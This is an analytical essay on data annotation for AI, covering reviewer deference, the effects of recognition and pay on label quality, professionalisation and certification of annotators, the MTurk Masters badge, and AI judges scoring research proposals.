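Accuracy has fallen from 89.6 to 84.8 per cent, but agreement between the annotator and the reviewer has risen from 68 to 84 per cent. A requester who tracks only agreement will think the team has improved.

The loss is the same if the annotator speaks freely but the third person automatically sides with the reviewer in half of the disputes. A requester can guard against this by hiding from the third person who gave which label. To stop annotators giving way early, the requester can have them record their labels before they learn the reviewer's opinion and not penalise them for every disagreement.

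### When the reviewer should prevail

A reviewer who is much more accurate than everyone else should have the last word. If the reviewer is right with probability r, and the annotator and the third person are each still right 80 per cent of the time, letting the third person settle disputes gives an accuracy of

0.8r + 0.8 × (0.8(1 − r) + 0.2r) = 0.64 + 0.32r

The first term covers items that the annotator and the reviewer both get right, and the second covers disputes that the third person settles correctly. The reviewer does better alone when r is greater than 0.64 + 0.32r, or above about 94 per cent.

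| Reviewer's accuracy | Reviewer always prevails | Third person settles disputes |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80.0% | 89.6% |
| 90% | 90.0% | 92.8% |
| 97% | 97.0% | 95.0% |

A toxicologist who is right about 97 per cent of dangerous doses should overrule two laypeople. If the requester can't afford a third person, they should prefer the reviewer's label even if the reviewer is only slightly more accurate. But the requester has to measure that advantage on items with known answers, because a senior title doesn't guarantee it. If the reviewer is right only 70 per cent of the time and the annotator 80 per cent, letting the reviewer overrule the annotator loses 100 correct labels in every 1,000.

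Deference is also right when the label is meant to express the requester's policy. The client decides whether an SUV counts as a car in the petrol station video, and a majority of annotators can't prove the client wrong. A reviewer can still misread the policy, so a dispute about its meaning should go to whoever wrote it. The hierarchy in Buenos Aires suited this well because questions could reach the client.

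The client's authority doesn't extend to facts. The Sofia client could decide that "old woman" meant a woman over 65, but not whether a particular woman in a photograph was 66. If the client overruled an annotator about her age without knowing who she was, it would only replace one guess with another. A requester could have reviewers record whether they changed a label because the annotator had misapplied the policy or because they disagreed about the facts. The requester could then send the factual disputes to someone who doesn't know which label came from the reviewer.

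## Does recognition make people label better?

Hiding annotators' titles from whoever settles a dispute can improve the final labels even if no annotator works differently. Recognition might also improve the labels annotators submit. Suppose a requester starts calling its annotators safety specialists, raises their pay, credits them by name and answers their questions about the instructions, and accuracy then rises from 80 to 85 per cent. Better annotators may have applied, or the existing ones may have taken more care. Someone may have pointed out a confusing rule, or the requester may have stopped overruling people who were right. The cause matters because a requester that only needed a clearer rule could have made the same gain without the new title.

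Each explanation needs its own test:

| Route | What recognition changes | Evidence that would isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Who applies and who stays | Different adverts shown at random, with everyone treated alike once hired |
| Effort | How carefully people work | Recognition given at random to people who have already accepted the job |
| Reporting | Whether annotators point out flaws in the instructions | Instructions revised with and without annotators' comments, each tried on new annotators |
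| Weighting | Whose label the requester keeps | The same labels combined under different rules and checked against known answers |

Researchers can study weighting with labels they already have, as Snow and colleagues did when they gave more weight to reliable crowdworkers' votes. To study selection, effort or reporting, they have to treat people differently and compare the results.

### Purpose and thanks

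In *Breaking Monotony with Meaning* (2012), Chandler and Kapelner ran an experiment on 2,471 crowdworkers in the United States and India who thought they were doing an ordinary task on Mechanical Turk. After a short video and a quiz, the workers clicked on the centre of each cell in a series of medical images, each containing 90 cells. The first image paid 10 cents, the second 9, and so on down to 2 cents, and workers could stop whenever they liked. Chandler and Kapelner thanked one group and explained that they were helping cancer researchers find tumour cells. They told a second group only to mark "objects of interest". They told a third group the same, but also warned them that nobody would record their work.

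| | Purpose and thanks | No explanation | Work discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished at least one image | 80.6% | 76.2% | 72.3% |
| Finished five or more | 45.6% | 37.1% | 34.3% |
| Cells marked within two pixels of the centre | 67.6% | 65.1% | 61.4% |
| Average hourly earnings | $1.34 | $1.41 | $1.49 |

Giving people a purpose and thanking them led them to do more work for slightly less money per hour. The effect on accuracy is uncertain. When Chandler and Kapelner analysed the images one by one, the gain was 0.7 percentage points with a standard error of 1.7, so the data are consistent with anything from a loss of about 2.6 points to a gain of about 4.

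Purpose may also have made workers more careful in ways the comparison doesn't show. Without it, roughly 5.5 per cent of the workers who stayed (4.4 of every 80.6) would have left the task. If those people were 20 points less accurate than the rest, they lowered the group's average by 1.1 points. Purpose also led more people to keep labelling for longer, and accuracy was about 14 points lower after the tenth image than on the first five.

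Telling people that their work would be discarded had a clearer effect, lowering accuracy by 7.2 points. Chandler and Kapelner suggest that people have no reason to click carefully if nobody will check. Their closing survey fits this explanation better than the idea that workers stop caring when a requester treats their work as worthless. Workers whose labels were going to be thrown away rated the task's meaning at 3.44 out of 5, only slightly below the 3.54 in the group given no explanation of the task. However, the survey covered only people who finished, and those who found the task most pointless may have left.

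Even the purpose group's results don't isolate the effect of recognition, because workers received the thanks and the explanation together. American workers in that group rated the task's meaning 1.3 points higher than others did, but rated the recognition they received only 0.5 points higher, so most of the effect probably came from the explanation.

### Pay against purpose

Higher pay is also a form of recognition, but researchers had mostly found that it makes crowdworkers more willing to accept a task, or faster at it. In *An Assessment of Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation on Task Performance*, Rogstadius, Kostakos and colleagues (2011) tested whether purpose could improve quality where pay did not. In their Mechanical Turk experiment, presenting a task as a way of helping others improved the quality of the work.

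In *Significance of Task Significance in Online Marketplaces for Work*, Ren and Curley (2022) ran one laboratory experiment and one field experiment in which they told some workers what the task was for and who would benefit. Quality improved only among workers who could later recall this explanation, and most could not. Presenting it in a richer media format didn't help people remember it. Raising pay by 50 per cent had no effect on quality.

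The finding about recall is weaker than it looks, because Ren and Curley could decide who saw the statement but not who remembered it. Suppose 40 per cent of workers are careful and label 90 per cent of items correctly, while the other 60 per cent hurry and get 75 per cent right. Suppose also that only the careful workers remember the statement, and that it changes nobody's behaviour. Workers who remember it would then score 90 per cent, against an average of 81 per cent among those who never saw it, so the statement would seem to add nine points even though it had no effect. Ren and Curley found that command of English and personality affected recall, and both could plausibly affect work quality too. A fairer test compares everyone who received the statement with everyone who did not.

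The result on pay is also limited, because a bonus on a short task only tests whether people already doing the work will try harder. Requesters pay professional rates mainly to attract people who wouldn't do the work for less, and the result can't show whether $150 an hour attracts a lawyer who would never work for $16.

Pay can even do harm if it rewards the wrong thing. *How not to motivate online workers* applies an argument by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom that people paid more for what is easy to measure may neglect what is hard to measure. A requester can easily count labels per hour, but can rarely tell whether an annotator read both answers to the end. The same problem arises when the reward is praise or a title. If the requester honours annotators for speed, they will probably work faster, and if it honours them for agreeing with colleagues, some will start guessing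 what their colleagues will say.

### An award for people who already know their work matters

Kosfeld, Neckermann and Yang (2014), in *Knowing that You Matter, Matters!*, come closest to a direct test of recognition. They hired 413 students in Hangzhou, China, to type survey answers into a database for two hours for 50 yuan, about $8. They told some students that researchers were waiting for the data. They told others that the data had already been entered but one researcher insisted on having it done again, and an assistant's manner suggested that this was silly. In each condition, some students received only the fixed wage and others earned an extra yuan per survey. In additional groups, the student who entered the most surveys received a smiley button in front of the others.

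| Average number of answers entered | Work seemed pointless | Work seemed important |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage only | 1,598 | 1,844 |
| With the award | 1,889 | 1,853 |
| With extra pay per survey | 1,736 | 1,941 |

A button worth almost nothing raised output by 18 per cent among students who thought the work was pointless, about twice as much as extra pay did, but it made practically no difference among those who thought the work was important. If the effects of importance and the button had added up, students with both would have entered 1,598 + 246 + 291 = 2,135 answers, 282 more than they did. Extra pay raised the output of the group with important work to 1,941, so those students weren't already working as fast as they could.

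Kosfeld and colleagues explain this with a theory by the economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole. People work partly to look good to themselves and others, and each additional reason to look good adds less motivation than the one before. If this is right, a doctor who believes she is making medical advice safer may not work harder for a title, while a crowdworker who doesn't know what the labels are for might respond to a little acknowledgement. The experiment doesn't show this directly, because all the participants were students doing the same job.

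The award also differs from expert recognition. It was a prize in a public contest, so some students may have been competing rather than responding to respect. It went to whoever entered the most answers, so it gave students no reason to be more accurate. Kosfeld and colleagues found no systematic difference in mistakes between the groups, but two thirds of the students had error rates below 1 per cent. Copying answers from paper is so easy that even a strong effect on care would have been hard to detect.

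### Who takes the work

Telling people more about a task can change who does it as well as how hard they try. *Trade-offs in motivating volunteer effort* (Lyons and Zhang, 2019) reports an experiment on the largest online platform where volunteers help scientists with research. Lyons and Zhang told some volunteers more about what the task would achieve and others more about the labour it required. Both kinds of information reduced the number of contributions and raised their quality. *Research as Leisure*, an account of the same experiment, attributes this to a better match between volunteers and the task. In a companion survey experiment, some people who decided against volunteering after reading the information gave money instead.

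Label quality can rise because different people take part, even if nobody gets better at labelling. For example, 100 volunteers might each label ten images, with 60 of them right 90 per cent of the time and 40 right 70 per cent of the time. Their average accuracy would be 82 per cent. If a fuller description put off half of the less accurate group, accuracy would rise to 85 per cent, but the number of labels would fall from 1,000 to 800 and the number of correct ones from 820 to 680. A requester with plenty of applicants would welcome this trade, but one looking for the few psychiatrists willing to label chatbot answers might not.

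Purpose attracted paid workers in Chandler and Kapelner's experiment, whereas the information in Lyons and Zhang's put volunteers off. Volunteers on a science platform probably already assume that the work is worthwhile, so they may mainly have learned from the new information whether they would enjoy it. A meaningful description may also attract different people. In *You are What you Turk*, a thesis based on data from 325 Mechanical Turk workers, traits such as concern for others predicted how attractive people found tasks that matter to someone. But the thesis is about attraction to tasks, so it doesn't show whether these workers would label better.

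Selection also makes it hard to tell whether the titles that requesters give to good performers improve their work. If a platform awards a badge to its most accurate workers, badge holders will outperform the others even if the badge has no effect on them.

### A say in the instructions

Labelling instructions are rarely complete. A requester collecting pictures of cats may not have thought about cartoon cats, and workers who guess differently aren't being careless. Chang, Amershi and Kamar (2017) argue in *Revolt* that screening workers doesn't solve this problem and can lead requesters to reject honest work. In their system, several crowdworkers label each item, and when they disagree, they explain their labels and read one another's explanations. They then sort the disputed items into groups, such as "cartoon cats", and the requester decides afterwards which groups to count. The system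 produced good labels without detailed guidelines, although it cost more than ordinary labelling.

Requesters can also use workers' comments to revise the set of labels. Park and colleagues (2024) had 16 people who build machine learning systems test DynamicLabels, a tool that organises crowdworkers' feedback on a set of labels. The feedback helped them notice weak categories and cases they might have overlooked. Crowdworkers gave useful feedback through both tools without receiving a new title or credential. Asking annotators for feedback may therefore matter more than giving them a new title, at least when the instructions are flawed.

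Annotators still have to believe that a comment is worth making. Staiger, Schmidt and von der Oelsnitz showed 145 people on a German crowdwork platform descriptions of imaginary tasks, and found that the option of receiving feedback made them feel more committed to the requester. Commitment might make annotators more willing to report a confusing rule, but the experiment measured only attitudes, since nobody carried out the tasks.

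*A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (Rosenthal, Hanafi and colleagues, 2025) gives a better view of what requesters miss when annotators can't reach them. In this year-long IBM study, two groups of annotators wrote test conversations with an AI system that looks up passages and bases its answers on them. They had to ask hard questions, find relevant passages and correct the system's answers. Seven annotators worked inside IBM and could message or call the researchers at any time. The other forty worked for an outside company, whose representative passed on instructions and comments once a week.

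The internal annotators told the researchers what confused them about the tool and the instructions, and the researchers used these comments to improve the materials for both internal and external annotators. The external annotators never commented on the training materials, but many of the same problems turned up in their finished conversations. So a requester who hears no complaints from a vendor's annotators has little reason to assume the instructions are clear.

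The internal group also produced better work by the researchers' measures:

| Average per conversation | External, pilot | External, main phase | Internal, pilot | Internal, main phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions asked | 4.0 | 4.2 | 3.7 | 7.6 |
| Answers corrected | 1.1 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 7.0 |
| Different relevant passages | 4.5 | 7.3 | 4.0 | 17.1 |

Internal and external annotators did about equally well in the pilot, but their results diverged after the researchers asked both groups for harder conversations. This counts against the idea that the internal annotators were simply better from the start. Some of the later gap is only a difference in length, but internal annotators also found more different passages per question, about 2.3 compared with 1.7 for external annotators.

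Reviewers accepted 87 per cent of the internal conversations and 69 per cent of the external ones in a sample of the main-phase work. The true gap was probably wider, because the external annotators' company had already rejected 309 of their 800 conversations. If the sample was typical, only about 42 per cent of the 800 would have passed both checks. However, the reviewers were the internal annotators themselves, and Rosenthal and colleagues acknowledge that the reviewers may have preferred their own group's work. The reviewers also accepted 72 per cent of conversations written by a language model, slightly more than from the external group, though the model's conversations drew on a narrower range of passages.

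Pay could explain much of this gap. IBM's own annotators earned an hourly wage, while the external ones were paid only for each accepted conversation. Once the researchers asked for longer and harder conversations, the extra work reduced what external annotators earned for their time but didn't affect the internal annotators' pay. All the internal annotators reported spending at least 45 minutes on a conversation, while most of the external ones reported less. Five of the seven internal annotators had at least five years' experience, whereas 16 of the 24 external annotators who answered the survey had less than three. The two groups were also credited differently. The paper thanks eight people by name, presumably from IBM's side, but credits the external annotators only through their company's name. Direct contact very likely helped, but the comparison can't separate its effect from those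 of pay, time and experience.

### Working closely with a small team

In *Annotator in the Loop*, Schmer-Galunder, Wheelock and colleagues (2024) gave annotators several kinds of recognition at once. They hired two groups of four through a staffing agency to label online comments for qualities such as curiosity, respect and moral outrage. The annotators worked 17 hours a week for ten weeks at $15 an hour, and one group's pay later rose to $18. They helped rewrite the definitions of these qualities during training, then met a researcher every week to discuss difficult comments.

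Their agreement was much higher than in an earlier crowd project of similar size. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.248 higher on average across five qualities. The gain was largest for curiosity, from 0.193 to 0.625, and smallest for constructiveness, from 0.314 to 0.435.

Several things besides respect could have produced this. The researchers interviewed candidates for half an hour and chose people who wrote good English and could explain their reasoning. Clearer definitions also help, even without a close relationship between researchers and annotators. Before hiring the team, the researchers ran two pilots with 40 crowdworkers each. Refining the definitions between pilots raised agreement on almost every quality, from 0.09–0.25 in the first to 0.12–0.43 in the second. The pay rise can't explain much, because it went to a group that was already fast and consistent.

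Weekly discussion also raises agreement directly, whether or not it makes labels more accurate. One annotator valued learning that "we were all, more or less, on the same page". If a confident colleague persuades three others to see sarcasm as curiosity, alpha goes up and the labels get worse. Schmer-Galunder and colleagues acknowledge that alpha doesn't measure annotation quality. To find out whether discussion helped, they could have had annotators label some comments alone before and after each meeting, and compared both sets of labels with what the commenters said they had meant.

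The annotators' accounts are better evidence that reporting works. They said the definitions needed more detail as the project went on, and one advised the researchers not to finalise them until after the training week. New difficulties kept appearing weeks into the work. A requester who asks for comments only at the start would miss these, and a crowdworker who does 20 items and leaves may never encounter them.

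### From marking cells to judging chatbots

None of the studies discussed here randomly assigned recognition to annotators producing preference or safety labels. The closest experiments used cell images, data entry and short online tasks, so their results apply to this work only where annotators make errors for similar reasons.

Effort matters most when people know how to do a task but might not bother to do it well. Anyone can click near the centre of a cell by slowing down. Suppose an annotator gets 25 of 100 comparisons of medical answers wrong, 10 because she is reading too fast and 15 because she doesn't know the drug. Recognition that stopped her reading too fast would raise her accuracy from 75 to 85 per cent at most. Careful research might remove some of the other 15 errors, but the GPQA results suggest a limit, since skilled people from other fields did poorly even with unrestricted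 web access. Studies of simple tasks may therefore overstate how much motivation can improve specialist labels.

These results may also understate the effect of recognition. Data entry left almost no room for improvement, while a preference label can require someone to read two long answers and check several claims, and they can often cut corners without being noticed. Annotators who stay for months also have a reputation to protect, unlike people doing a single task for a few cents. Chandler and Kapelner warn that their results don't easily extend to longer employment. Over time, a job title's effect could strengthen as people grow into it or weaken as they stop noticing it.

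Recognition might make some labels worse by the requester's standard. An annotator who has been told she is the expert may feel free to ignore a rule she thinks is foolish, such as the one that required NVIDIA's annotators to flag the novelist's question about a makeshift bomb. She might also be more willing to tell the requester that she disagrees with it. The experiments on cells and surveys don't show which would happen, because their instructions gave people nothing to disagree with.

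A trial of recognition need not be large. A requester could hire annotators on identical terms and then randomly give half of them a specialist title and credit by name, keeping pay, time limits and instructions the same. Both halves would label some hidden items with known answers. Suppose average accuracy is 80 per cent, annotators' underlying accuracies have a standard deviation of 8 points, and each person labels 100 of these items. The variance of the measured scores is

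0.08² + (0.8 × 0.2) / 100 = 0.0064 + 0.0016 = 0.008

By a common rule of thumb, a trial has about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference d if each group contains 16 × variance / d² people. For a gain of 3 percentage points, that is

16 × 0.008 / 0.03² ≈ 142

NVIDIA's pool of more than 6,400 annotators was easily big enough for the trial. Giving each person 1,000 test items instead of 100 would reduce the number of annotators needed only to about 117, because most of the variation is between people. The requester would have to test the effect of giving annotators a say in the instructions separately, and by team, because otherwise one annotator's good suggestion would improve the instructions for everyone in the trial.

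## Could annotation become a profession, and where does the comparison break?

If a requester calls its annotators specialists, they lose that title when the contract ends. A doctor keeps her title when she changes hospitals because an independent body has examined her and the law reserves the title for people who pass. Similar recognition could let annotators carry proof of their skill from one requester to the next. Some differences between annotation and established professions exist because annotation is a young occupation, while others come from how developers use labels.

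| | Medicine and law | Annotation in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Body of knowledge** | A science or a body of law that universities teach | Practical labelling skill, plus knowledge of whatever subject the task concerns |
| **Training** | Years of study and supervised practice | Minutes to weeks, usually for one project |
| **Control of entry** | A licence, under standards that the profession helps to set | Each platform or requester decides; some certificates exist, but few buyers need to ask for them |
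| **Association** | Speaks for members and often sets standards | Mostly unions and campaign groups concerned with pay and conditions |
| **Code of conduct** | Breaking it can end a career | The requester's rules and confidentiality agreements |
| **Discretion** | Wide, within professional standards | Narrow, within the requester's guidelines |
| **Liability** | Clients can sue and regulators can investigate | The requester can reject work or close an account |
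| **Duty to a client** | The client's interests come before the practitioner's | Follow the requester's instructions |

Several of these gaps could close. Annotators could write a code of conduct in a few months, and a college could teach them to read guidelines and recognise their own biases. Liability is harder to establish. A surgeon's mistake involves a known patient and date and leaves a record, whereas the requester averages an annotator's label with others and trains a model on thousands of the results. If the finished chatbot recommends a fatal dose, nobody can trace that recommendation to one annotator's choice, so lawsuits and disciplinary hearings could do little to keep annotators careful.

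It is also unclear to whom an annotator would owe a professional duty. Parsons justified professional privileges on the grounds that patients can't judge their treatment, but the technology company that pays an annotator can check the work with its own test items and statisticians. It is the chatbot's user who can't judge the work, and the user has no contract with the annotator. A financial auditor is a closer comparison than a doctor, because the audited company pays the auditor, who reports to shareholders under standards the company didn't write. An annotator with a comparable duty to users would sometimes have to refuse the paying company's instructions, and few companies would accept that.

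### How much of the job an annotator holds

Abbott's division of professional work into diagnosis, inference and treatment helps show which parts annotators do. Suppose a chatbot recommends a medicine to a pregnant user. The annotator marks the answer "unsafe: medical", which is a diagnosis, but the requester chose the categories. If the real fault is that the chatbot didn't ask how far along the pregnancy was, and no category covers missing questions, the annotator has to use one that fits badly or let the answer pass. The guidelines rank the reasons for preferring an answer, which settles much of the inference. Engineers then choose the treatment, such as retraining the model or adding a filter, and the annotator may never learn which they chose.

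Diagnosis alone can support a profession. Radiologists and pathologists mostly diagnose and leave treatment to colleagues, but their own specialties decide what counts as a tumour, they can ask for another scan or sample, and they sign the report. Professionals who write rubrics for AI developers come closer to this position than other annotators do, because they choose criteria that other people or AI judges will apply. However, the requester can still change the rubric without asking them.

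Abbott's point about fixed rules also implies that clearer guidelines make it easier for a requester to give the work to lower-paid people or to a machine. Annotators who report a confusing rule, as IBM's internal team did, therefore improve the labels but make themselves easier to replace.

### Doctors and lawyers who label

A cardiologist who labels chatbot answers already belongs to a profession, but her licence certifies that she can treat patients. Its designers had no reason to test whether she can use a five-point scale consistently or notice when she favours answers written in the style of a colleague, so it is weak evidence of either skill, though she may be excellent at both.

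A physician who works as an annotator also loses some of what her expertise depends on. In a clinic she can ask what other medications the patient takes, order a test and see him again next week. When labelling, she often gets a fixed text and no follow-up. The physicians in HealthBench disagreed more when information was missing.

When a licensed clinician works as an annotator, her profession's safeguards mostly don't apply. Medical regulators rely heavily on complaints, and a careless label leaves no patient to complain. Confidentiality agreements also make it unlikely that her colleagues will see the label. A requester can reasonably treat her licence as proof of medical knowledge, but should test her labelling separately.

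Annotators who are already licensed in another profession complicate any plan to professionalise the rest. If doctors judge medical answers as doctors, and lawyers judge legal answers as lawyers, each established profession can claim the annotation work in its field. Annotators without another profession would be left with general work, where a credential adds least and automation is easiest.

### Certificates, unions and platform rules

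China has gone furthest towards making annotation an official occupation. Its labour ministry recognised the "AI trainer" in 2020, and the national standard that followed includes data annotators and has five skill levels, with level 5 the lowest. In 2026, Shanghai's AI industry association (上海市人工智能行业协会) is examining candidates for levels 5, 4 and 3 and issuing the certificates itself. Applicants must be at least 16 and meet the standard's education and experience requirements.

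The state has industrial reasons for this. 中国信息通信研究院's *数据标注产业发展研究报告* (2025), a government research institute's report on the annotation industry, describes labelling as a bridge between raw data, algorithms and practical uses, and refers to a December 2024 National Data Administration policy to develop the industry. Companies can also use 中国软件行业协会's *数据标注工程师能力评估规范* (2021), a China Software Industry Association standard for assessing "data annotation engineers".

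The content of these tests shows how hard the occupation is to define. *人工智能数据标注专项职业能力考核规范*, a test specification from Guangdong province, gives 60 per cent of the theory marks to annotation and machine learning, 30 per cent to computers and networks, and 10 per cent to probability. Its practical exercises include sorting pictures of faces and cells, and drawing boxes around pedestrians and number plates. An examiner can mark these exercises against a correct answer, but that is much harder when the task is to choose between two replies to a grieving user.

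A contest in Shenzhen treats the AI trainer as closer to an engineer. Its rules, 人工智能训练师职业技能竞赛执委会's *深圳市第十六届职工技术创新运动会暨2026年深圳技能大赛—人工智能训练师职业技能竞赛技术文件* (2026), require competitors to program in Python, train image-recognition models and design workflows for AI agents. Professional ethics and the code of conduct together account for 5 per cent of the theory marks. An annotator who advances by learning these engineering skills is therefore likely to leave annotation, much as the subordinates Abbott describes learn parts of a neighbouring occupation's work.

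None of this amounts to occupational closure. The Chinese certificates are evidence of skill, but employers may hire people without one. State agencies and industry associations run the tests, whereas in Freidson's model members of an occupation control their own training and credentials.

Elsewhere, annotators have organised mainly as workers. The African Content Moderators Union, Kenya's Data Labelers Association and the Alphabet Workers Union campaign over pay, contracts and dismissals. Organising as workers may be a better place to start than certification, because annotators who fear reprisals can't make much use of a certificate. The schoolteachers Larson describes also owed more of their autonomy to their unions' political power than to credentials.

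A different approach, proposed for India, is to treat labelling as extra income for people in other jobs. For *The Algorithmic-Human Manager*, Kumar and Narayanan (2026) interviewed 16 drivers, delivery riders and other gig workers, along with 21 people who deal with the industry. They recommend a network of annotation companies and training charities that would offer such workers labelling tasks. This would open the occupation to more people, many of whom closure would shut out.

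International rules on platform work can make annotators' jobs fairer, but they cover annotators only as workers and don't certify their judgement. The International Labour Organization's definition of a platform worker, which Kumar and Narayanan reproduce, includes people who work online, whatever their employment status. The European Union's Platform Work Directive, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, gives platform workers rights over their data and over automated decisions. It applies only to work done in the Union, so it doesn't cover an annotator in Nairobi whose client is in Paris.

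### Would closure raise quality?

Economists have studied licensing in many occupations by comparing places with stricter and looser rules. Licensing can raise quality by keeping out people who would do the work badly. It can also make the service scarce and expensive, so some customers buy less or go without.

Kleiner and Kudrle (2000), in *Does Regulation Affect Economic Outcomes?*, compared American states with different licensing rules for dentists. They examined the teeth of new Air Force recruits, which reflected the care the recruits had received in their home states. Recruits from states with tougher licensing didn't have better teeth, although dentists in those states charged and earned more.

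Midwifery gave a different result. In *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health*, Anderson, Brown and colleagues (2020) compared American states and cities that introduced midwifery laws at different times between 1900 and 1940. They found that requiring midwives to hold a licence reduced deaths among mothers by about 7 per cent.

The two results are compatible. Kleiner and Kudrle compared stricter and looser licensing among dentists who had all trained. The early midwifery laws imposed a minimum standard where there had often been none, in work where a little knowledge of hygiene could prevent fatal mistakes. If the same pattern holds for annotation, a basic test might help with labels where an annotator's ignorance is dangerous and hard for the requester to detect, such as those on drug doses. Moving from a basic test to a long qualification would be less likely to help.

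A third study is less encouraging for annotators who hope a licence would impress buyers. Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues (2020), in *Consumer Protection in an Online World*, examined a large platform for home services such as plumbing. Customers gave far more weight to prices and reviews than to whether the platform had verified a worker's licence. Stricter licensing rules were associated with higher prices and less competition, but not with more satisfied customers. Customers may not notice dangerous wiring, so their satisfaction is an incomplete measure of quality.

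A requester can also buy accuracy by hiring more people, which limits what a certificate is worth. Suppose uncertified annotators label 75 per cent of answers correctly, certified ones label 80 per cent correctly, and everyone's mistakes are independent. A majority vote of five uncertified annotators is then right 89.6 per cent of the time, the same as a majority vote of three certified ones. The requester saves money by hiring certified annotators only if each charges less than five thirds of the uncertified price. If closing the profession to uncertified annotators doubled pay, the requester would spend 20 per cent more for equally accurate labels.

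If uncertified annotators share a blind spot, adding more votes won't remove it. It could then be worth paying several times the ordinary price for annotators whose certificate guarantees that they know about dangerous drug interactions. Restricting the work to certified annotators is therefore easiest to defend in narrow subjects where errors are serious and hard to notice, which are also the subjects where doctors and pharmacists already hold licences.

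### What Amazon's "Masters" badge shows

The closest thing crowdworkers have to a professional title is Amazon's "Masters" badge. Amazon uses software that monitors workers' performance to decide who gets the badge, and workers can lose it if their results decline. They can't apply for it, and Amazon doesn't publish the exact criteria.

Early research suggested that paying extra for Masters on Amazon's Mechanical Turk was not worth the money. In *Reliability of MTurk Data From Masters and Workers*, Rouse (2020) compared Masters with an unrestricted sample, using a personality test in one study and a cognitive ability test in the other. The Masters' answers were no more reliable in either study. *Quality control questions on Amazon’s Mechanical Turk (MTurk)* cites another study, by Loepp and Kelly, as evidence that Masters cost more without giving better data.

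Trenge and Griffith (2024), in *Master Turkers*, even found that Masters did worse. They analysed answers from 309 people, whom they paid 12 cents each to complete two ten-question scales. Their measure was Cronbach's alpha, which is high when people's answers to questions on the same topic go together. In its standardised form, for ten questions with an average correlation r between them, it is

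α = 10r / (1 + 9r)

On a self-esteem scale, alpha was 0.76 for ordinary workers and 0.34 for Masters, implying average correlations between items of about 0.24 and 0.05. The gap was much smaller on a scale of positive feelings, where the alphas were 0.82 and 0.73.

The weakness is that Trenge and Griffith asked people whether they were Masters and didn't check. About half said yes. Some were probably clicking "yes" or "agree" to everything, which would produce this pattern of results. Half the self-esteem questions are reversed, so a person who agrees with all of them claims to have both high and low self-esteem, which lowers alpha. The scale of positive feelings has no reversed questions, so the same habit does little to lower its alpha. The study may have found only that careless people claim to be Masters, in which case we can't use it to judge real ones.

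Shimoni and Axelrod (2025), in *Assessing the quality and reliability of the Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) data*, avoided this problem by using Amazon's own filter to recruit Masters. In 2024 they gave American workers a questionnaire about mobile phones that asked every question twice in different words and included five attention checks, such as whether a person newly diagnosed with cancer is likely to feel glad. They then repeated the experiment with new people and a questionnaire about boredom. More than 1,300 people took part across the two experiments and a check on Masters' approval ratings.

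| First experiment | Masters | No requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Passed all five attention checks | 90% or more | Under 20% |
| Average correlation between a person's answers to the original and reworded questions | About 0.7 | 0.11 |

Workers with an approval rating of at least 95 per cent, the threshold many researchers use, did barely better than workers chosen without any requirement. Masters also cost much less per careful answer. Shimoni and Axelrod paid $2 per person in the first experiment. With Amazon's usual 40 per cent fee, an ordinary worker costs $2.80, and the extra 5 per cent fee for a Master brings that to $2.90. If 20 per cent of ordinary workers and 90 per cent of Masters pass the checks, each person who passes costs $14.00 among ordinary workers and $3.22 among Masters.

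Shimoni and Axelrod give two reasons why earlier researchers may have missed the difference. Cronbach's alpha can be high even when workers are careless. If half a group picks 1 or 2 at random for every question and the other half picks 6 or 7, alpha will be close to 1 although nobody has read the questions. Loepp and Kelly never tested the difference between the two groups statistically. The workforce has also changed. In 2019 other researchers still found good data from workers with no special status, so there was little for the badge to improve.

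On balance, the best current evidence suggests that the Masters badge helps requesters find workers who pay attention. It doesn't show that the badge made anyone more careful, or that Masters could tell a sound medical answer from a dangerous one. Masters were 45 years old on average, compared with 33 for workers recruited without requirements, so hiring only Masters also gives a less typical sample of crowdworkers' opinions.

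Amazon can withdraw the badge when someone's work gets worse, while a doctor normally keeps her licence unless something goes badly wrong. This probably makes the badge a better guide to current performance. It also leaves all the power with Amazon, since workers have no say in the criteria.

### Short projects, secrecy and powerful buyers

An occupation can't sustain long training unless people can earn back its cost. Suppose a certificate takes 100 unpaid hours, the annotator could have earned $20 an hour in that time, and the certificate raises her pay by $3 an hour. She needs about 667 hours of work to recover the $2,000. A small contract like those Lambert describes lasts six weeks, or 240 hours at full time, so she would need nearly three in a row, and many annotators can't count on getting even one.

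Secrecy prevents annotators from building a shared body of knowledge. Doctors publish unusual cases and lawyers can read past judgments, but annotators often sign agreements that forbid them to discuss their tasks. A team that discovers a recurring fault in medical answers therefore can't warn a team at another company. Someone who has labelled well for three years may also have only a payment history to show the next employer.

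Requesters also have different standards. One company's rules may treat a chatbot's failure to mention that it is an AI as dangerous, while another's, like those of VERA-MH, treat it as a lesser fault. No professional association could certify an annotator's answer as correct for every requester. It could certify her skill at learning unfamiliar rules quickly, applying them consistently and noticing where they are incomplete, but each requester would still set the standard.

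A few large companies buy much of this work. This puts annotators in a position like that of Larson's nineteenth-century engineers, whose scientific knowledge didn't free them from powerful employers. The annotators' position is even weaker, because the buyer can move a project to another country in days.

### Replacement by AI judges

Expertise built into objects, which Abbott thought a minor threat in 1998, is now the most serious one. An AI judge costs a small fraction of what an annotator costs, so a developer may prefer it even if its labels are somewhat worse. AI judges are strongest where somebody has written down what to look for. For example, an AI judge using the VERA-MH clinicians' 30-item form agreed closely with the clinicians' majority view.

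They have done much worse at judging research ideas on AI safety. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had a language model write research proposals and asked experienced safety researchers to score them. For each question, four researchers scored the proposals independently, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Among judgements in which the researchers had strong confidence, agreement rose from 53 per cent before discussion to 68 per cent afterwards. Keeping only pairs of proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale, and limiting how often one proposal could appear, left 92 pairs with estimated agreement of 77 per cent.

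The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' preferred proposal 60 per cent of the time. For random guessing on 92 pairs, the standard deviation is about 5.2 percentage points (√(0.25 / 92)), so 60 per cent is just under two standard deviations above chance. Baig and colleagues found no other model that clearly beat guessing. Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

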